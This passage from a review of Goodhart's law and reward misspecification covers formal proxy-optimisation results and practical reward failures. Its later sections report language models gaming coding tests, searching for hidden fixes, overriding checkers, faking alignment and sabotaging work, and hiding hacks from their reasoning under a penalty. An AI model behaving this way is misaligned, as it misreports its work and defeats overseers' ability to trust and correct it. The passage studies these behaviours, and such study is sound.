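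Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true utility keeps rising with the proxy threshold if true utility has no upper limit and errors are independent of it, with tails thinner than any exponential. Yet in experiments with language models, described in a later section, true performance falls after enough optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true utility.

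### When errors depend on true utility

Kwa and colleagues give a simple example of such dependence. Suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other outputs. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true utility, and neither the utility nor the error has a heavy tail. But an excellent output can score 10 only if its true utility is ten standard deviations above average, while a mediocre one can do so with an error of about five standard deviations, which is far more likely. As the threshold rises, almost every output that passes is mediocre.

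Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes. They use "strong" only for cases where true utility falls to its minimum, a narrower meaning than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper.

| Outcome | What happens as the proxy threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative and true utility approaches its maximum | Power-law true utility with a lighter-tailed error |
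| Benign | The correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero, but true utility still approaches its maximum | Normal true utility and normal error |
| Weak | Expected true utility stays below its maximum | Evenly spread true utility with an exponential error |
| Strong | Expected true utility falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst outputs |

For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the regression formula. If a is the variance of true utility, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, raising the threshold by one point adds about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) to expected true utility. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is 0.8 points if the two are independent. It drops to 0.71 if better outputs tend to have larger errors (c = 0.25), and rises to 1 if they tend to have smaller ones (c = −0.25). The gain never changes sign as the threshold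 rises, so if raising the threshold helps at first, raising it further also helps.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's conclusion that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when tails are light is too general. Their proof covers only the case where true utility and error are jointly normal. The example with mediocre outputs also has light tails, but its different kind of dependence is enough to stop the gains.

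The damage can be much greater when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on true utility. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, true utility has a minimum of 0 and averages 1 at the start. The error follows a power law, and large errors go with low true utility. If the density falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 20, expected true utility is about 0.0025. In an earlier case from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true utility has no minimum. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true utility, but its tail gets heavier as outputs get worse. Expected true utility then falls without limit as the threshold rises.

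Such dependence could arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to want more of whatever it has shown them. The proxy was the users' estimated satisfaction, calculated as if they were less easily influenced than they were. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that the version with the highest proxy score can be far from the best even when the overall correlation is high.

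### An example with three outputs

The economist Joshua Gans gives an even smaller example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A language model answers a prompt in one of three ways, two of them common and one rare.

| Answer | Starting probability | True utility | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

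The proxy score is 60% true utility and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. On the starting policy's outputs, the proxy looks excellent because its correlation with true utility is 0.88. It correctly ranks A above B, but it scores C, the worst answer, 0.16 above B and only 0.02 above A.

Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/t) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting policy maximises the expected proxy score minus t times the KL divergence, so a smaller t means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. At t = 0.05, for example, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.89, 0.05 and 0.05.

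| t | Probability of C | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from B to A because the gap between their proxy scores is large. This raises true utility. Once B has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the proxy score further is to move probability from A to C, and each such move gains 0.02 in proxy score but loses 0.5 in true utility.

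The damage comes from dependence between the proxy's error and an answer's true value, since the proxy overrates only the worst answer. Heavy tails play no part, because every proxy score lies between 0.48 and 0.64. The starting policy rarely produces the worst answer, so the mistake barely affects the correlation that a designer would check before training. A penalty with t = 0.05 would have prevented most of the harm, but a designer who could see only the proxy scores would have no reason to stop there, because the scores keep rising all the way down the table.

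## What happens when a hand-written reward omits or misweights something?

The engineer's formula for the cleaning robot has no term for the vase, so damaging it cannot lower the robot's score. If steering round the vase takes time that the robot could spend collecting dust, a robot that maximises the formula will drive straight through it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of such omissions. They describe the state of the world with one number for each feature that people care about, and true utility rises with every feature. Each feature has a lower bound. Because resources are limited, a cost function also rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed budget are possible. The proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one. Neth calls the omitted features "unmentioned". The AI system changes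 the state step by step, by any route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

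Suppose every lower bound is 0 and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a true utility of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the rewarded pair, true utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four features reach 5. The proxy is then only 10. It can still climb to about 14.1, but only if diversity and well-being drop to 0, which reduces true utility to about 14.1 as well, below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculated the outcome for every pair of features the designers could have rewarded, and each time true utility eventually fell below its starting value.

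### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Diversity and well-being would end at their lower bounds under many other budgets too. When the system settles on a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature the proxy omits must be at its lower bound. If one were above it, the system could lower that feature a little, which would reduce the cost without changing the proxy. It could then use the freed budget to increase a feature the proxy includes, and the proxy would rise above its supposed maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare such incomplete goals to the wish of King Midas, who starved because everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold.

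Neth points out that this proof uses only the proxy and the cost function, not true utility, so it also covers proxies that track something nobody values for its own sake. Suppose people care only about x, and a designer rewards y because the two have always gone together. If x and y draw on the same budget, maximising y drives x to its minimum. A robot rewarded for rooms that look clean on camera would eventually spend no effort on areas the camera can't see.

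The proof depends on the shared budget, because lowering an unmentioned feature must free something the system can use to raise its score. This is plausible for time, money and attention, but not for everything. If the vase stands in a room the robot never enters, breaking it frees nothing. The result also covers only the state in which the system finally settles, not how long it takes to get there.

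It is also not always a loss when a feature ends at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If both features have a lower bound of 0, maximising the proxy sets y to 5 and x, which the proxy omits, to 0. This gives a true utility of 10, the highest possible.

### When does the omission do harm?

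Another of Neth's examples has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires. The best choice is to allocate 10 to each, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. But suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only happiness.

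If the world starts with 3 of each, it has used 16 of the 20 units in the budget, so happiness can rise to 3.58 before beauty has to fall. The table shows one route from there to the proxy's maximum.

| Beauty | Highest possible happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than 0.08 to happiness, but a system rewarded only for happiness will still give it up. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25. A world that starts with 2 of each ends in the same place, but there the same omission raises true utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

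Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee harm from any starting point, and they settled on compactness. For every level of true utility, the set of states that are within budget and reach at least that level must be compact when the lower bounds are ignored. This means roughly that any change, taken far enough in one direction, either breaks the budget or brings true utility below that level. The example meets the condition because happiness can never exceed 4.32, so beauty can't fall without limit unless the total does too.

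They proved that compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, meaning that maximising the proxy takes true utility below any given level, however low, if the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in the example, the highest possible happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would end at −5.68.

Diminishing returns are one source of compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. They show that compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, given some further conditions on the utility and cost functions. When happiness is at 4 and beauty at 2, a little extra budget adds four times as much true utility if it goes to beauty. The proxy still directs all of it to happiness.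 (One remedy is to change the proxy as the sensitivities change, which a later section discusses.)

One of Neth's two objections to compactness is that the guarantee applies only when lower bounds are low enough, and real bounds may not be. For example, the world that starts with 2 of each satisfies compactness but still gains from the proxy, because beauty can't fall below 0.

The other objection is that compactness excludes every true utility function that has a floor. If utility can never drop below 0, for example, every state reaches the level −1, so the set of states that are within budget and reach that level includes every state within budget. That set isn't compact because the budget doesn't limit how low a feature can go. Yet a floor doesn't prevent the harm. Neth passes the total x + y through the function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which squeezes it between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking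 of any two states. Compactness then fails, but the best state is still 3.32 of each, and the proxy still leads to a world without beauty.

The second objection can be partly answered. The proof that compactness leads to harm applies to each level of utility separately, so it can leave out levels at or below the floor. In the squeezed example, the sets for all levels above 0 are compact, and a low enough bound on beauty still brings true utility as close to 0 as one likes. The first objection is harder to answer because it concerns how low features can go in practice.

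### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every possible state that maximises true utility has at least one feature that the proxy omits and that is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lower bound, so it can't reach the best state. The happiness example meets this condition, since its best state contains 3.32 of beauty. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, only some of whom the proxy represents. A good settlement would hardly leave all the unrepresented people with nothing.

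A proxy can miss the best state without making things worse, so the Actual Balance condition compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy to the end must then do harm. In the example, the best world without beauty is worth 4.25, so the condition holds if the present has 3 of each feature and is worth 6, but fails if it has 2 of each and is worth 4.

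An academic department that rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish might gain at first, even if each paper becomes a little less significant. Actual Balance holds if a department whose papers had no significance at all would be worse than today's department, however many papers it published. This judgement needs only a ranking of states, so compressing the utility scale, which breaks compactness, does not affect it.

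Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof shows that every unmentioned feature ends at its minimum, and the condition adds that any such state is worse than the present. The dispute is therefore about how much the missing feature matters. Neth argues that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that minimising everything we fail to measure would upset that balance. This is convincing for something like trust or clean air, but less so for a vase, since an owner might accept a broken one in return for a spotless house. Also, a designer who doesn't know what she has left out can't check the condition.

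When differences in utility are meaningful, the size of the harm is easy to define. Neth's "ideal proxy loss", which corresponds to regret, is the true utility of the best state minus that of the state that maximises the proxy. In the example, it is about 2.4. "Actual proxy loss" replaces the best state with the present one. It is 1.75 for the world that starts with 3 of each feature and −0.25, a gain, for the world that starts with 2 of each.

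Ideal proxy loss also limits how much utility is worth giving up for better measurement. If finding out and maximising true utility uses up more than 2.4 units of utility, the proxy is the better of the two options. For example, if it uses up 3, the best state is worth only 3.64 after the deduction, against 4.25 from the proxy. Doing nothing may be better than both, as it is for the world that starts with a utility of 6.

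### Naming every feature is not enough

Suppose the designer does remember beauty but gives it too little weight. The proxy is now happiness plus a fraction of beauty, with the same budget as before.

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
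| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty lowers true utility by only 0.17. The loss grows as the weight shrinks, and at 1/19 the result is no better than if the designer had left beauty out.

The small errors do little harm here because each extra unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last, which stops the system from going to an extreme. They can do more harm under other budgets. Suppose two features share a budget of 10, each unit of either uses 1, and true utility is the sum of their square roots. Five units of each is best, with a true utility of 4.47. A proxy that gives 1 point per unit of one feature and 1.01 per unit of the other puts the whole budget into the second, and true utility drops to 3.16. This proxy includes both features and weights them almost equally, but it omits their diminishing returns.

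In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define a "tradeoff proxy" as one that depends on all the features people care about, and only those, and rises continuously with each. It can differ from true utility only in how it trades one feature off against another. They prove that if the features have limited ranges, every point on the Pareto frontier (the states where no feature can rise unless another falls) is the unique maximum of some tradeoff proxy.

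Any maximum of a tradeoff proxy must lie on the frontier, because at any other point some feature could rise without another falling, and the proxy would rise with it. Cross and colleagues then pick any frontier point and construct a surface that touches the set of possible states only there. They build a proxy that is constant along the surface and higher beyond it, so the chosen point maximizes the proxy. The worst tradeoff proxy can therefore bring true utility down to its lowest value on the frontier.

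They illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant. Its reward has only two features, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system has reliable data on both, and an increase in either always raises its score. With a limited budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or poor ones for many. At one extreme, it serves as many meals as the budget allows and customers get no satisfaction, and some rewards that increase with both features are highest at exactly that point. Including both goals in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee the compromise the owners may have expected.

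A tradeoff proxy at least avoids pure waste, since it always leads to the frontier. It can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is also on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that this requires an odd arrangement, in which every other possible state is better than the worst one on some feature and worse on another. The happiness example rules this out, because the worst world has no happiness or beauty, while even the world without beauty has 4.25 of happiness.

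The theorem establishes that harmful proxies exist, not that designers are likely to write them. Cross and colleagues say that estimating the likelihood would take assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and their model has none. (They also study proxies that rarely disagree with true utility, which a later section covers.)

The list of features is unlikely to be complete. In an informal account of the work, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross admits that a system with only the restaurant's two goals might fund the robbery of a richer restaurant. Cross also mentions Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile", which describes powerful AI systems whose designers left out a single human value. The future might repeat one experience for ever if they forgot boredom, or contain nobody to have experiences if they forgot consciousness.

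### When the proxy does better than expected

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising a proxy raises true utility less than maximising true utility would, which is true almost by definition. The second is that maximising the proxy hard enough eventually lowers true utility. Armstrong shows how to construct counterexamples to the second claim. If it holds for a proxy U and a true utility V, it fails for someone with the same proxy whose true utility is 2U − V. Once U is rising and V is falling, this person's true utility rises more than twice as fast as the proxy.

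In the happiness example, U is x and V is x + y, so 2U − V is x − y. Someone with this utility function likes happiness as much as they dislike beauty. When the system drives out beauty, it raises that person's utility from 0 to 4.25, the highest possible value, although nobody told the system that beauty was bad.

One commenter on the post calls this cheating, because the new utility function, 2U − V, contains the proxy U. If U is GDP and V is human flourishing, then 2U − V is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", and of course it goes up with GDP. Armstrong replies that the proxy is easy to define, so V and 2U − V are about equally hard to define, and the difficulty of defining human values can't explain why we expect harm with one and not the other. He concludes that the expectation must depend on something specific about human values, or about what we know of them.

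Armstrong also offers more natural examples. In one, people care about average welfare, and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so if the proxy reaches 100, average welfare must be at least 100. But average welfare can still fall along the way. If two people have a welfare of 0 and 100, and a policy brings both to 40, the proxy rises by 40 while the average drops from 50 to 40. Another example uses a proxy that grows more slowly than true utility, such as its logarithm. As a commenter observes, this proxy leads to the same choices as true utility whenever the outcomes are certain, so the apparent benefit comes only from the difference in scale.

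Another commenter suggests a better counterexample with increasing returns, where the true utility is X² + Y and the proxy is X. If X and Y share a budget of 10, spending everything on X yields 100, while an even split yields 30. Leaving Y out of the proxy matters less as X grows. The commenter compares this to a game in which a player who practises only the expert strategy, and not the beginner's, may do badly at first and very well later.

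An omission, then, does lasting harm only if people want more of the missing feature and that feature competes for resources with the ones the proxy includes. The harm from losing it must also outweigh the gains elsewhere, which is most likely when further gains are worth less and less. Many human values seem to fit this description. Extra income matters less to someone who is already rich, and few people would give up all their friends for it. But in the models, this is an untested assumption about people.

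The harm also depends on which features the designer chooses to reward. Armstrong notes that Goodhart effects are much weaker if the underlying variables are replaced with others, such as a smoothed minimum of the original ones. In the happiness example, the designer could reward only the lower of the two features, though she would have to measure beauty to do so. The system couldn't raise this reward by sacrificing either feature, so it would end with 3.32 of each, the true optimum.

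## How have hand-written rewards failed in practice?

The best-known failure of a hand-written reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play it, using the game's score as the reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

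The score in CoastRunners had worked well enough for people, who wanted to win the race anyway. DeepMind (2020) treats the failure as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent along the way so that it learns faster than it would from the final result alone. Shaping can change which policy is optimal unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives each position a number, such as the fraction of the course completed, and rewards the agent for changes in that number. Moving from 20% to 30% of the course adds 0.1 to the reward and moving back subtracts 0.1, so a full circle adds nothing if there is no discounting. In CoastRunners, every target hit added to the score and nothing was ever subtracted, which made circling the optimal policy.

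### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and narrow scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures by making mistakes on purpose. They took four simulated tasks, wrote down a true utility for each so that they could measure it, and trained agents on nine flawed proxies. They distinguish three kinds of flaw, which they illustrate with road traffic:

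- Wrong weights: the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A city wants short commutes and little acceleration, to reduce emissions, but penalises acceleration too lightly.
- Wrong concept: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time.
- Narrow scope: the proxy covers only some places or times. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, congestion may move to the local streets.

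| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true utility fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic rules | Health costs penalised too lightly | Weights | No |
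| Epidemic rules | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (a flying game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces points | Concept | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes |

"Suddenly" means the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its neural network passed a certain size. (A later section discusses how true utility changes with optimisation pressure.) Wrong concepts did harm in three of four cases, and wrong weights in only one of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits the happiness example in the previous section, where halving the weight on beauty did little harm. A "No" in the table can change with longer training. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, true utility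 rose at first and then fell.

The average-speed proxy failed where a side road joins a highway. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled with little disruption, while larger ones stopped those cars on the side road permanently. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 slow to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it never moves and the others continue at 30, the average is about 28.6, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

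The insulin case is a less convincing example of failure. The proxy was the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues defined true utility as the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. The study priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment, so whether the proxy failed depends on whose values count as true utility.

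### How engineers write rewards

Since Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, their results don't show how often engineers make such mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked at rewards that engineers had actually written. They reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely, often by writing to the researchers.

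One test of ten hand-written reward functions for driving compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The total reward could be calculated for nine of the functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

Another test uses the break-even lotteries from the first section. Suppose a reward function gives a total of 100 for a completed 10-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash halfway. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at nine completed trips per crash, or one crash every 95 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the same nine reward functions and compared it with American accident figures. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would approve of a car that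 crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say we shouldn't judge by road standards.)

Knox and colleagues propose that the penalty for crashing can start small and rise to its true value as the car's driving improves. This is their reply to the objection that a realistic penalty would teach a car that is just learning to drive never to move. The lower penalty is a temporary training aid and doesn't change what the engineers ultimately want.

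At least 13 of the 19 publications also used shaping rewards, for example for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely and found that none described which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real goal.

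Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a formula, trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the formula and tried again. This probably explains why the review found no blatant loopholes like the boat's, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward. Trial and error is less likely to reveal a loophole that appears only with longer training or on unfamiliar roads. Knox and colleagues also object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed function.

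*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that trial and error is common outside driving too. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had used it for their most recent reward. Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

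Although the task was simple, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode it for every placement of the food and water. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps away, the optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible. An agent that stands by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on every step. An agent that goes to the food and back, and is lucky enough to eat ten times before it gets thirsty, earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step.

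Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The simplest reward, one point for each step without hunger, would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants added shaping.

Trial and error can also fit a reward to one training set-up. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the grid by how well an agent trained on each one did the real task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had also tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them abandoned a reward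 that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. The study covers only one toy task, but rewards for real tasks can go wrong in many more ways.

### Tests and answer checkers

Developers of current language models use explicit rewards wherever a program can check the result. A mathematical answer earns the reward if it matches the known solution, and code earns it if it passes a set of tests. These rewards can still be hacked, although people often assume they are hard to hack because no human opinion is involved. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

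Software tests can fail as rewards by accepting wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often this is possible in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests and known fixes. A language model tried to write a patch (a change to the code) that passed the tests but behaved differently from the known fix. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. The tests were the same, so tests that are adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

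A patch can behave differently from the known fix without being wrong, since the difference may not matter. A stricter count in the same audit includes only differences in cases that the problem description mentions. Of 873 solution attempts from a set used to train another model, 19.4% passed their tests but differed from the fix in such a case. Training on these attempts teaches the model to imitate patches that miss part of the problem.

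Tests can also reward correct code that a model obtained in the wrong way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that tests check only the final state of the code. A model can pass them by finding the published fix in the project's history, editing the tests, or writing code that handles only the examples it can see.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the published fixes and checked whether models would still look for them. Nearly every model did on at least some problems, mostly the hardest ones. They searched the project's history, then the version-control system's data files, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers were available. That is plausible, but the behavior of finished models can't establish how they learned it.

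### Does the habit spread?

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small Qwen models in an artificial coding environment where a model could earn the reward by overriding the program that checked its answer. It then gave the models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, between 5% and 40% looked like exploits, depending on the model and the stage of training. The models now used a new kind of exploit, writing the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their code, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick.

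*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested many models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another, which suggests that hacking is not a fixed trait. The two results are compatible because training on a flawed reward can make hacking more common overall, while the rate in each task still depends on how easy the loophole is to find.

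In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers studied how learning to hack rewards in coding tasks affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it in coding environments the company actually used, where it learned to hack. In later tests the model also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that the hacks were allowed. The success of the last remedy suggests that the damage came partly from the model learning to do something it thought was forbidden. Because the researchers taught the model about the hacks, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such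 effects.

### Rewards for style and penalties for words

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored correctness. The model earned points for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of its response. It was instructed to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

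Sahoo and Shenk say the resulting model stops committing itself, and they argue that not answering is the best policy under such a reward. Their proof shows only that not answering earns the same reward as answering, because it assumes that a response can be equally long and lawyerly either way.

The length limit is a simpler possible explanation. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses probably hit the limit before they reached the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned preference for not answering, and that a test with a higher limit would do so. About 35 responses did contain an answer, and 65.7% of those were right, compared with 55.6%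 before training, but the sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

Either way, the reward caused the collapse. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A short correct answer would therefore have needed a correctness bonus of more than about 2 points to outscore a long empty one.

A penalty is also an explicit reward, and it can fail by being applied to the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent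 in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The developers wanted fewer hacks, but the penalty measured mentions of hacks, which the model could reduce without changing its solutions. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

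### What a better reward can repair

Most known failures have been harmless. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but warned that the same kind of mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most published examples are benign and add that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The grid task supports this view, since a simple correct reward was available. Google's run also supports it, since shielding the reasoning from the penalty stopped the decline in open discussion. Sahoo and Shenk propose putting the answer first, capping the reward for length and penalising missing answers, but they haven't tested these changes.

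Software tests are harder to repair. In the audit of SWE-bench tasks, language models wrote extra tests to catch the faulty patches, but 61.9% of the new tests rejected the known correct fix. Using them as rewards would have meant rejecting correct patches instead of accepting faulty ones. Better tests also wouldn't reveal whether a model copied its solution. In Gui's experiment, removing the answers didn't stop models from searching for them.

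Marklund and colleagues argue that failures of hand-written rewards may not stay harmless. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, such as curing a disease or keeping an electricity grid running, leaving the system to find the means. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but a far more capable robot that maximises a badly specified objective may rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount also avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

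The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its proxy. The boat and the coding models fall far short of that. The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, whereas in the cases that designers repaired, someone noticed the failure and changed the reward before much damage occurred. The record of harmless failures is therefore good evidence about systems people can watch and correct, but much weaker evidence about systems whose failures are hard to see or undo.

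## Can a reward be inferred from how people behave?

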